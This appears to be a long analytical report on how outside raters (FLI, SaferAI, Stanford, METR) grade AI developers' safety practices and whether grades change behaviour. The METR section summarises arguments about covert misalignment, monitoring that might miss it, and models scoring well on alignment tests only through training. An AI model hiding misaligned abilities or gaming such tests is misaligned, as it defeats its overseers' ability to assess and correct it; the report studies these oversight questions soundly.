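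The researchers split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. A company scored a point for each indicator if, by the end of 2024, it had published enough evidence that it had done what the indicator describes. The researchers used only information from the companies themselves, not leaks or journalism. Two of them independently scored every company on every indicator, and the whole team settled the disagreements.

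The sixteen companies scored 53.3% on average, ranging from 13.3% for Apple to 83.3% for OpenAI. All of them reported what their models can do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had tested for every type of risk on the White House's list, and only those two had agreements to share non-public information with the US government. The average for labelling AI-generated content was 92.2%, but half the companies make no audio or image models, and most of those received full marks automatically.

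Protection of model weights had the lowest average score. The paper gives it as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, because one passage counts Palantir as meeting none of the three indicators and a table counts it as meeting all three. Either way, at least ten of the sixteen companies scored zero. Some of these companies hardly develop models, so the commitment made little sense for them.

SaferAI also graded eight of these companies, which allows a rough comparison:

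| Company | SaferAI | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% |
| Meta | 21% | 67% |
| Google / Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 50% |
| Cohere | 8% | 43% |

The two orders are similar, with a rank correlation of about 0.86 (1 would mean they were identical). Meta moves the most, from third to joint fifth, which puts it below Google, where AI Lab Watch and FLI also rank it. The score levels differ because SaferAI compares companies with mature high-risk industries, whereas Wang and colleagues gave a point for meeting a minimum standard. Meta, for example, got the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

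The match suggests that SaferAI's ranking isn't just a product of its own checklist. It is weaker evidence that the ranking tracks what companies do, because Wang and colleagues also rely on what companies choose to publish. A company that guards its model weights carefully but publishes nothing about it would score badly in both studies. Large developers publish more, which could account for much of the correlation.

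### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can also examine a company's argument that its models are safe. Anthropic's 186-page *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers February to July of that year. In the section on misalignment, Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could use covertly, that the misalignment it knows about would do little harm, and that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. It also expects its monitoring and other safeguards to stop much of any remaining harm. It rates the overall risk as "low", up from "very low" in its previous report.

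Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of confidently ruling out misalignment, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. They also thought less of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence would support, because of examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version.

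If the risk is low mainly because the models' abilities are limited, it will grow as they improve unless the safeguards improve too. That makes METR's agreement with Anthropic less reassuring.

METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describes its own review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing Anthropic's comments.

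METR had taken a similar view of Anthropic's earlier reports. In March, it accepted that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but found several of the supporting claims weak (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). In May, it concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research (METR, 2026).

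In a further review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold by then. SaferAI can give a company marks for defining a threshold clearly, but it doesn't check whether the company notices when a model has crossed it.

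None of this contradicts Anthropic's first place in the rankings. SaferAI's top score is only 34% and FLI's top grade is a C+, so a company can rank first even if its safety argument has large gaps. METR's reviews cover only Anthropic, so they can't show that OpenAI or Google DeepMind should rank higher. A rater who marked Anthropic down for these reviews would be penalising it for openness, because METR can't criticise a risk report that a company hasn't published.

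### Objections to the raters

Critics often complain that ratings of this kind reward paperwork, since a company could raise its SaferAI score by writing a better document and changing nothing else. Stelling and colleagues reply that a company ought to publish the practices they look for. Detailed promises may expose it to legal liability, but frameworks exist to provide that accountability. They read a low score as a sign that the risk management described in the framework, taken at face value, is probably inadequate.

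A framework's grade doesn't measure a company's safety, although there is a good case for grading frameworks, strengthened by the Californian law that lets the state fine a company for breaking its own. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports a dispute over Anthropic's record. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, had listed actions that counted against it, including its decision to give up unilateral promises to slow down or stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered with a list of safety measures that had cost the company money, such as strict biology filters and the delay of its Mythos model. A rater who reads only frameworks would mark Anthropic down for abandoning the promises without taking the delay into account.

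Percentages can also make a grade look more exact than it is. Stelling and colleagues accept that reasonable people could disagree about whether a passage deserves 25% or 50%. On a criterion of average weight, that choice changes the total by about 0.4 points (25 ÷ 65). Three such choices would eliminate Meta's lead over Google DeepMind.

In the White House study, the two scorers initially gave the same answer in 75.6% of cases, which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. Two people guessing at random would have agreed roughly half the time, since about half the final answers were yes. A yes-or-no question also leaves less room for disagreement than SaferAI's seven possible marks. SaferAI has no comparable figure, because its second pair of researchers reviewed marks that colleagues had already given.

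SaferAI does publish its reasons for each mark, and numerical scores make it easier to follow a company over time. The scores are precise enough to distinguish Anthropic (34%) from Cohere (8%), but not Meta from Google DeepMind. They also shouldn't be read as measurements of risk. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may only have taught the models to do well on those tests. Until better methods exist, nobody can say how much safer a company becomes when its score rises by ten points.

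Another objection is that the raters share a particular view of catastrophic risk. FLI treats Existential Safety as a separate domain, although it notes that the leading governance frameworks don't explicitly cover the subject. One of its seven reviewers, David Krueger, started a well-known public statement on AI risk. FLI concedes that its reviewers' backgrounds inevitably shape their judgments.

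Companies can lose marks for disagreeing with a rater about which risks to cover. Cohere explains in its framework that it leaves out nuclear risks and models that copy themselves because it considers the research on them immature. SaferAI still gave it no more than 10% for justifying what it excludes. A reader who shares Cohere's doubts could reasonably think that score too harsh.

This objection weakens the absolute grades more than the companies' ranking. Wang and colleagues found a similar ranking using the White House commitments, which cover many ordinary concerns, such as privacy and bias. Anthropic also leads FLI's Current Harms domain. Cohere signed the Seoul commitments, which concern severe risks, so SaferAI can fairly ask how the company deals with those risks.

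The raters have policy aims, and some have ties to the companies they assess. FLI grades companies on their lobbying over AI safety laws, and its panel includes the founder of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation. A company that opposes a bill because it thinks the bill is badly written could lose marks for that. FLI says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest, and its staff don't set the grades. The effect on the overall grade is probably small, because lobbying is one of ten indicators in one of six domains and would count for about a sixtieth if reviewers weighted the indicators equally. SaferAI has a more direct conflict, which it discloses, because it helped G42 with its framework.

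METR's ties to Anthropic have drawn stronger criticism. In September 2026 Amodei promised outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) responds that METR has too few staff for the job and that Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Gyges also quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

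These ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic's reasoning in several published reviews, but its dependence on Anthropic for access is a more serious concern. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic shared extensive non-public data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions and describe in general terms what was redacted, but readers have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

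## How is a low grade supposed to change a developer's behaviour?

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) can't fine a company or block a model's release, so a low grade changes a developer's behaviour only if somebody with influence over the developer cares about it, or if the developer's own staff find it useful. The raters and their supporters have proposed several ways this could happen, but most of the evidence comes from other industries.

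### The original race to the top

Anthropic used the phrase "race to the top" in September 2023, when it announced its Responsible Scaling Policy and before anyone had graded a framework. Its argument relied on commercial incentives rather than embarrassment. Under the policy's pause commitment, Anthropic had to solve the safety problem before moving on to more powerful models, so a company eager to build a better model would have a reason to work on safety. Anthropic hoped that if other frontier developers adopted similar policies, competition would push all of them to work on safety.

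This works only if the pause is binding. A developer that can waive its own pause can build the better model first and deal with the safety problem later. According to FLI's reviewers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all since weakened or dropped their pause commitments (Axios, *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

Anthropic's Dario Amodei described how concern for reputation can change a developer's behaviour in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. His example was interpretability, the study of how models work internally, which Anthropic had funded for years without a commercial use for it. Other companies then started similar teams, and Amodei thought some did so to avoid looking less responsible. He also said he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down why they chose Anthropic.

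Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, and researchers at Google and OpenAI had published interpretability work before Anthropic existed. Still, his version needs rivals who mind looking worse and a way for outsiders to see who is worse, which a scorecard provides. It doesn't need a binding pause. The Future of Life Institute (2025) adopted the phrase for its own index, with a video in which its president, Max Tegmark, discusses driving a race to the top among AI companies.

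### Bad press

The letter grades given by the Future of Life Institute (FLI) suit headlines. FLI lists articles about its first index in TIME, IEEE Spectrum and Tom's Guide, all published between 12 and 16 December 2024. IEEE Spectrum's headline was "Leading AI Companies Get Lousy Grades on Safety". Tegmark told TIME in July 2025 that he wanted people to see easily which companies were "walking the walk". Both FLI and SaferAI hoped that repeating their ratings would give companies an incentive to improve.

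A company can also respond by disputing the grade. Google DeepMind told TIME that the ratings did not take all of its safety work into account. That is a fair criticism of SaferAI, which grades only written promises, but any company could say the same because outsiders never see all of its safety work.

A low grade is also less embarrassing when every company does badly. In July 2025, SaferAI rated no company better than "weak", and FLI's highest grade was a C+. A reader might reasonably conclude that the whole industry is unsafe, which could help a campaign for regulation but gives each company less reason to feel singled out.

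A low grade can change a developer's behaviour only if people notice it. In the discussion under Stein-Perlman's *Introducing AI Lab Watch* (2024), a reader assumed that the project was meant to put pressure on developers and would therefore need public attention. Stein-Perlman replied that attention had been part of the original goal, but that he had realised weeks earlier that he was not on track to get it. He launched the project anyway, largely to get feedback on whether to continue.

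Stein-Perlman thought that a scorecard designed to attract public attention would need criteria that more people could agree with and that focused less on existential risk. A credible organisation would have to run or endorse it, and recognised experts would have to do the scoring, ideally by a set process. He ran AI Lab Watch alone and without funding, and thought that even a thousand times more public attention would still leave it with little. He expected someone else to produce such a scorecard soon. FLI's index, which came out less than eight months later, is close to what he had described, with an expert panel and a domain for current harms.

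By the time Stein-Perlman rebuilt his scorecard in 2025, he saw it mostly as a collection of information. In *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he defended keeping the percentages, saying they told readers a lot and a more cautious design would not. That September, he posted a notice on the site, without giving a reason, that he was no longer maintaining it and might return to it or hand it to someone else. He had said at launch that feedback would determine whether he kept spending most of his time on the project or mostly dropped it, so a lack of interest may have played a part, but that is a guess.

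### Recruits and staff

Stelling and colleagues write that companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or their relations with regulators. They cite four works for this, but the support is weak.

Two of the four cited works are about recruitment. Daniel Turban and Daniel Greening found in 1997 that companies with better independent ratings for social performance were more attractive to prospective employees. A 2008 article in MIT Sloan Management Review discusses how companies can use social responsibility to compete for talent. The third work is a reference-book entry on naming and shaming corporate offenders. The fourth is a study of sexual activity and contraceptive use among Nigerian adolescents, presumably cited by mistake.

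All four appeared before any AI developer had a frontier safety framework, so they can't show how developers respond to grades. Turban and Greening's result supports part of the argument, because it suggests that applicants consider a company's reputation. But it doesn't show that badly rated companies changed anything to win applicants back.

Recruitment may still matter more for AI developers than for most companies. They compete for a small number of researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety, and losing a few could slow a project. But these researchers often know people at several developers, and probably learn more about safety there from those contacts than from a grade. A company with a bad reputation for safety can also hire people who don't share the raters' concerns.

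### Regulators, investors and customers

Stelling and colleagues also expect other people to use the ratings. Regulators could check whether a framework meets legal requirements and find gaps that need new rules. Campaigners could use the results to argue for those rules. Investors could learn how exposed a company is to AI risks, and businesses that build products on a model could see what risks they might take on.

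Of these groups, regulators have the most direct power. Tegmark puts much of the blame for poor safety practices on the lack of regulation. He told Fortune (2025) that competition gives companies an incentive to rush even if they have the best intentions. If he is right, FLI's index may do more good by persuading legislators than by embarrassing companies.

Laws can also work against the ratings. A company's lawyers might prefer a vague sentence that scores badly with SaferAI to a precise one that could lead to a fine in California. A law that specified what frameworks must contain would avoid this problem, because companies could not reduce their liability by promising less.

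Investors and customers have weaker reasons to act. If someone used a model to make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be the developer's investors or customers. A bank that buys access to a model may worry about errors and leaks of customer data, but SaferAI's criteria concern catastrophes, and the bank is likely to care more about the model's price and ability. An investor would lose money if a catastrophe ruined the developer, but may think the developer is more likely to fall behind its rivals.

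### Lists of gaps and rivals' examples

A rating can also help a company that isn't embarrassed by a low grade. General advice to improve risk management leaves a company unsure where to start, but SaferAI suggests specific improvements, so a safety team that already wants a better framework can use the rating as a list of tasks. Detail matters more than publicity for this purpose, so a single letter grade from FLI would be much less useful.

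Rivals' frameworks can help such a team win an argument with its managers. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one company commits to a measure, others find it harder to say that the measure is impractical or premature. For example, OpenAI and Naver each have a board committee explicitly responsible for AI safety, and both scored 90% on that criterion. None of the other ten companies scored above 25%. G42 and Anthropic have firmly committed to outside reviews of whether they comply with their frameworks, while some others promise them only "as deemed appropriate".

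When the Future of Life Institute released its first index, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio similarly argued that such evaluations can highlight good practices and encourage competitors to adopt more responsible approaches.

A rival's promise is good evidence that a company can make the same promise, but weaker evidence that keeping it would be practical. Any company can easily set up a board committee, but a security system that could stop a foreign intelligence agency might slow down everyone who works with the model. The argument that a company can do what its rivals do is therefore strongest for governance, where companies also have the most to copy from one another.

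### What rated companies and law schools did

Environmental ratings provide better evidence of how organisations respond. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) studied several hundred companies rated by KLD, an agency whose ratings guided investors who wanted to avoid irresponsible companies. KLD had expanded its ratings to cover many new companies, so the study could compare pollution before and after a company's first rating. Companies that received poor ratings later improved their environmental performance more than companies with better ratings or none. The effect came mainly from companies in heavily regulated industries and those that had cheap ways to improve.

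Other studies of KLD's ratings are less encouraging for the raters. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) reports that, among companies that received some of the agency's first ratings in the early 1990s, those with favourable ratings then reduced their performance. If AI developers behave similarly, a scorecard could push xAI to do more while making Anthropic more comfortable about doing less. The overall effect would depend on which of them builds the more dangerous models.

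Sharkey and Bromley (2015) studied whether ratings of a company's peers also affect the company. Companies with more rated peers often had lower toxic emissions, although this depended on competition and regulation. A rater might therefore influence AI developers it doesn't grade, and counting only changes at graded developers could miss part of the effect.

American law schools responded to a ranking in ways that could raise their position without improving the education they offered. For *Rankings and Reactivity* (2007), the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder interviewed deans, staff and professors about the annual ranking by the magazine U.S. News & World Report. The schools had moved money towards whatever the ranking counted. Many spent more on scholarships for applicants with high test scores, since those scores raised a school's position. Some moved students with lower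 scores into part-time programmes that the ranking left out, or gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs so that they would count as employed.

AI developers differ from both groups in ways that mostly make the raters' task harder. American factories have to report their toxic emissions to the government, so Chatterji and Toffel could check whether pollution had fallen, but no comparable figure exists for the risk from an AI model. Law school applicants rely on one dominant ranking when they choose where to study, while few people choose an AI model by its developer's safety grade. A factory manager can usually estimate the cost of a filter, whereas a developer that delays a model may fear losing its position in the industry.

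The finding about regulated industries has become more relevant since the ratings began. If poor ratings work best in those industries, the European and Californian rules should make AI developers more responsive to them.

### A worked example with two developers

This example uses invented numbers. Two equally matched developers, A and B, each decide whether to pay $10 million for a safeguard. A rater then compares them, and the better-rated one gains $30 million through easier hiring and better press. If they tie, each gains $15 million.

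The table gives A's result in millions of dollars. In the last column, the safeguard also delays a model's release, so a developer that skips it takes $12 million of business from a rival that adopts it.

| Who adopts the safeguard | A's result if speed doesn't matter | A's result if speed matters |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 15 − 10 = 5 | 15 − 10 = 5 |
| Only A | 30 − 10 = 20 | 30 − 10 − 12 = 8 |
| Only B | 0 | 12 |
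| Neither | 15 | 15 |

When speed doesn't matter, A does better by adopting the safeguard, whatever B does. If B adopts it, A gets 5 by doing the same and 0 by refusing. If B refuses, A gets 20 by adopting it and 15 by refusing. B faces the same choice, so both adopt the safeguard.

In either case, adopting it wins A an extra half of the reputational gain. If G is that gain and c is the cost of the safeguard, both developers adopt it when:

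G ÷ 2 > c

If a safeguard costs $10 million, the reputational gain has to be more than $20 million. Both developers end up with $5 million, although each would have had $15 million if neither had adopted the safeguard. They would have good reason to dislike the rater, even if the safeguard made everyone else safer.

The commercial gain from speed reverses the result. If B adopts the safeguard, A now gets 12 by skipping it and only 5 by adopting it. If B skips it, A gets 15 by doing the same and 8 by adopting it. Both therefore skip it. With s as the gain from speed, the condition becomes:

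G ÷ 2 > c + s

In this example, any gain from speed above $5 million stops both developers from adopting the safeguard. If the gain is $12 million, the better rating would have to be worth more than $44 million to change their decisions. A fine of more than $7 million for skipping the safeguard would also change them, and this is Tegmark's argument for regulation. A developer might also promise to adopt the safeguard only if its rival does too.

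Developers are rarely evenly matched. SaferAI gave xAI about half of Anthropic's score, so xAI could add several safeguards and still rank below Anthropic. The safeguards would improve its reputation only if journalists and recruits paid attention to improvement as well as rank. That reputational gain may also be small, and nobody has measured it for an AI developer.

The example also assumes that the rater can tell whether a developer has the safeguard. Suppose instead that a developer can earn the same rating by rewriting its framework, which costs $1 million and causes no delay. The developer then always does better by rewriting than by buying the safeguard. Making the rating more influential would not help, because either choice would bring the same larger reputational gain.

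## Have developers' grades risen since the ratings began?

Grades in FLI's index rose during its first year and have mostly stalled since. Of the six companies FLI has graded in all four editions, four now score higher than they did in December 2024 and two score lower. SaferAI's scores are harder to compare because it changed what it was grading between its first two rounds.

### Four editions of FLI's index

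The first column comes from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024*, and the other three come from later editions of the index. The averages are simple means of the published scores.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
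| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C- (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D- (0.88) |
| xAI | D- (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D- (0.98) | D- (0.87) |
| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| Average of the original six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
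| Average of all companies | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

The original six companies' average rose 0.38 points in nineteen months, but the average for all graded companies is almost back where it started because FLI added three companies that score badly. An industry average from the index is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which companies it includes.

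Most of the improvement came between the first two editions, when OpenAI gained 0.78 points, Anthropic 0.51 and Google DeepMind 0.21. FLI also changed the index over the same period, cutting the number of indicators from 42 to 33 and shortening its company survey. Two of the seven reviewers, Yoshua Bengio and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, did not take part in the second edition, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell joined.

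Much of the jump came from one domain, which FLI called Transparency and Communication in 2024 and Information Sharing from 2025. Anthropic's grade there rose from a D+ to an A-, a gain of at least 2.0 points. If each domain counted for a sixth of the total, as it does now, that added at least 0.33 to Anthropic's overall score. With the same weighting, Google DeepMind's rise from a D to a B added at least 0.28 to its overall score. That score rose by only 0.21, so its grades in the other five domains must have fallen slightly on average.

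Some of the rise seems to reflect what companies published. OpenAI released a new version of its framework in April 2025, and its grade for frameworks rose from a D- to a C. FLI titled its press release *Google DeepMind falls behind OpenAI in latest safety review* (Hardin, 2025), although Google DeepMind's own score had risen.

### The leaders since 2025

The top three companies' scores barely changed between the last two editions. Anthropic's fell by 0.01 points, OpenAI's by 0.03 and Google DeepMind's by 0.07. OpenAI's grade still dropped from a C+ to a C because its score slipped just below the 2.3 cut-off, while Google DeepMind kept its C despite a larger fall.

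Changes this small could come from a reviewer or two. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute calculated a domain score only if at least three reviewers had graded the domain. If exactly three did, and one of them changed a grade by one step, from a C to a C+ for instance, the overall score would move by:

0.3 ÷ 3 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.017

With seven reviewers grading the domain, it would move by about 0.007. OpenAI's loss therefore amounts to between two and four one-step changes, in a period when two reviewers left the panel and one joined.

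Although the overall grades held steady, grades in individual domains moved in both directions. Anthropic's rose in four domains, including frameworks, and fell in Risk Assessment and Information Sharing. OpenAI's improved slightly on Current Harms and Existential Safety but fell from a C+ to a C on governance.

Both companies fell from a B to a C+ in Risk Assessment. Anthropic's grades over the previous year make this drop difficult to interpret. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) gave Anthropic a C+ and praised it as the only company to have run a trial with human participants to measure how much its flagship model could help with bioterrorism. In December, FLI gave Anthropic a B, although it noted that the company's latest round of testing had no such trial. In July 2026 there was still no trial, and the grade was a C+ again.

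Human trials are only one of six indicators in that domain, so the other five could have outweighed them. FLI also grades whichever model is a company's flagship at the time, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. A developer's grade can fall because it tested a new model less thoroughly, even if it hasn't dropped any policy. But if a developer can get a better grade after removing one of the domain's most expensive and informative tests, the grade is a poor guide to whether testing has improved.

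### Companies further down

Meta has risen in every edition since December 2024, when it came last with an F. Axios reported that by July 2026 Meta had a D+ and had moved from sixth place to fourth, while xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh.

Meta climbed two places to fourth in July 2026, but it would have come fourth even with its December 2025 score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had both fallen below that. Its score is better evidence of how much it improved. The score rose by 0.22, even though FLI had made the Current Harms domain harder for Meta by adding an indicator for major safety incidents. Meta's grade in that domain fell from a D+ to a D-, but it improved in four of the other five domains.

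xAI now scores lower than it did in the first edition. The new incident indicator can't explain this, since xAI already had an F for Current Harms. Its largest losses were in governance, from a D to an F, and Information Sharing, from a C to a D. According to the Future of Life Institute, xAI also failed to return the survey for the first time since the first edition. The survey affects grades in both of those domains, so some of xAI's fall may be a loss of information about the company rather than a change in how it works.

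DeepSeek's score has changed the most, from 0.37 to 1.02 and then down to 0.47. FLI first gave its reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation in December 2025, when DeepSeek and Z.ai both gained at least half a point. Reviewers still had the summary in July 2026, but both companies lost points. When a company publishes little, its grade depends heavily on how reviewers treat missing evidence. In the latest edition, some reviewers found little to assess in DeepSeek's governance, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against a whistleblower there. A half-point change in DeepSeek's score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the company did anything differently.

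### Grades for the frameworks alone

Grades in the Safety Frameworks domain have risen more consistently than overall grades. All six original companies have a higher grade in this domain than they started with.

| | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
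| xAI | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | F | D- | D- |

Meta and xAI improved mostly by producing a framework at all. Meta published its framework in February 2025, and xAI had a draft by that July. These were real changes that any rater would have noticed, but the Seoul deadline fell in the same period, so the ratings may not have prompted them.

Google DeepMind's rise from a D+ to a C+ in the second half of 2025 is less certain to reflect a better framework. SaferAI gave the company's framework 20% in July 2025 and 20% again in its December paper. In July, FLI used SaferAI's assessment for this domain. In December, FLI kept SaferAI's indicators but had its own reviewers do all the scoring, and two new people had joined the panel. Outsiders can't tell whether FLI's reviewers saw an improvement that SaferAI's checklist didn't capture or were more generous.

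### SaferAI's scores

*Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds* (Chow, 2024) reported that Anthropic scored highest in SaferAI's first ratings, in October 2024, with 2.2 out of 5, rated "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral "very weak", and xAI scored 0. In July 2025, TIME converted some of these scores into percentages to compare them with the second round. On that scale, Anthropic's 2.2 is 44%.

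| | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | about 28% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |
| Mistral | "very weak" | – | – |

Google DeepMind's first figure is an estimate based on Semafor's report that the company had scored twice as high as Meta. The table stops before SaferAI's July 2026 update.

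Scores fell for the two companies with the strongest reputation for safety research and rose for the two with the weakest. Much of this probably comes from SaferAI's decision to stop counting model cards and research papers, which most hurt the companies that publish a lot of research. Campos told TIME that Google scored comparatively low despite some good safety research because its policies contain few firm commitments.

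Anthropic also changed its document days before it released its Claude 4 models, removing a commitment to have defences against insider threats in place by the time it released models of that capability. Campos called this "very bad process". The change accounts for part of the fall in Anthropic's score, but probably not most of it, because Anthropic lost nine percentage points and an average criterion on SaferAI's checklist is worth about 1.5 (100 ÷ 65). SaferAI's researchers said that their more detailed method explained some of the differences in scores.

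xAI's increase is easier to attribute. In October 2024, Campos said the company had scored zero because it had published barely anything about risk management, and he hoped it would publish something within six months so that SaferAI could update the grade. xAI then wrote a draft framework, and no change of method could have produced a score of 18% for a company with nothing to mark. Meta's gain probably has a similar cause, since it also published its first framework between the two rounds.

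Between July 2025 and the December paper by Stelling and colleagues, no company's score in the table changed by more than two points. This is the closest SaferAI has come to a like-for-like comparison over time, though the period is short. Mistral drops out of the table because it has no framework to grade, whereas xAI got a zero under the first system for publishing almost nothing.

### Stanford's transparency index

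Researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) had the same difficulty with an older rating, the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It measures what developers disclose about their models, including training data, computing power used and effects on users. Developers get a point for each of 100 indicators they meet. The index does not measure whether a model is safe.

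The average score was 37 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and about 40 in December 2025. Taken at face value, these scores show that developers became much more open within seven months and then lost most of that gain.

For the first edition, the Stanford team searched for public information. For the second, it kept the same 100 indicators but asked developers to submit reports, which it then published. These reports included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators per developer. Without it, the 2024 average would have been about 41, four points above the first edition's average. Nearly all of the rise therefore came from information that developers disclosed because the team asked for it, although the comparison is inexact because the second edition covered four more developers.

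The prospect of being graded did lead developers to publish information they had previously kept private. But a developer can disclose what it already knows without changing how it builds or protects a model.

The 2025 average fell partly because the test became harder. The Stanford team added indicators on how companies acquire data, what they do with data from users, and how they monitor their models after release. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report*, for example, gives Anthropic no point for disclosing the usage data it trains on. The team also graded xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba for the first time, and xAI scored only 14. The team concluded that transparency had also deteriorated. They may be right, but the 18-point drop doesn't measure how much.

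### Comparing one edition with another

FLI has tried to keep its index stable, and its last two revisions were much smaller than the overhaul of early 2025. In December 2025 it replaced two robustness tests that nobody could repeat on newer models, added three indicators for voluntary commitments, and moved lobbying from the governance domain to Information Sharing. In July 2026 it kept all 35 indicators and added two, on safety incidents and military use. The trend since December 2025 is therefore more reliable than the trend since 2024, but it covers only two editions.

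Both raters could make older scores more comparable with newer ones without much difficulty. SaferAI could apply its 65 criteria to the frameworks that companies had in October 2024. Any difference between the old and new scores would then come from changes in the documents or inconsistent marking. Four of FLI's reviewers (Stuart Russell, David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Sneha Revanur) have sat on all four panels. FLI could publish the average of their grades for each edition, which would remove the effect of new reviewers without revealing any individual's grades.

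The effect of new laws on grades is harder to adjust for. FLI observed in July 2026 that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as European and American compliance deadlines approached. It also began showing reviewers the EU's Code of Practice in December 2025 and American state laws in the latest edition. Laws can therefore raise grades by making companies write more, but they can lower them if reviewers come to expect more. Reviewers may also expect more as models become more dangerous, even though FLI asks them to apply absolute standards. A company could then improve somewhat without its score rising.

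The gap between companies in the same edition is less vulnerable to these problems, because a stricter panel or a harder indicator usually affects every company. In December 2024, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind scored 0.83 points more on average than Meta, xAI and Z.ai. The gap grew to 1.20 in July 2025 and 1.22 in December 2025. FLI suggested that December that recent steps by some of the weaker companies could help to close the gap, but it had grown to 1.37 by July 2026. Since the first edition, the three leaders have gained 0.65 points on average and the other three 0.11. Of those other three, only Meta has improved steadily.

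## Did low scores lead developers to adopt new evaluations or mitigations?

Ratings have had a clearer effect on what developers disclose than on how they test or protect their models. Several companies began answering FLI's survey after losing marks in its index for not doing so, and the index may have contributed to Anthropic's decision to publish a whistleblowing policy. Meta is the most likely case of a low grade changing how a developer tests its models. It described far more thorough tests of its 2026 model than of its 2025 one, but new laws and the newer model's greater abilities explain the difference at least as well.

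### Four checks for crediting a rating

A developer that changes something after a low grade may have planned the change anyway. A rating deserves credit to the extent that a change passes four checks:

- **Timing:** the change came after the score.
- **Gap:** the change fixed a weakness that the rater had named.
- **Stated reason:** the company or its staff gave the rating as a reason.
- **Rival causes:** nothing else explains the change as well.

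These checks are strict. Companies have little reason to admit that a grade influenced them, and none appears to have done so publicly in the cases below. Ratings can also act alongside other causes, for instance when a safety team uses a bad score to strengthen a case already supported by a new law. A change that fails the checks is therefore poor evidence that ratings influence developers, but a rating may still have contributed to it.

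| Change | After a score? | Fixed a named gap? | Main rival cause | Link to a rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta answer FLI's survey | Yes | Yes | None obvious | Strong |
| OpenAI publishes a whistleblowing policy (2024) | Not FLI's | – | Row over staff agreements | None |
| OpenAI expands that policy (2026) | Yes | Partly | Californian law, a campaign | Weak |
| Anthropic publishes part of its policy (2025) | Yes | Partly | The same law and campaign | Moderate |
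| Google publishes Gemini 2.5 Pro's model card (2025) | Only older ones | No | Press criticism, Seoul promise | None |
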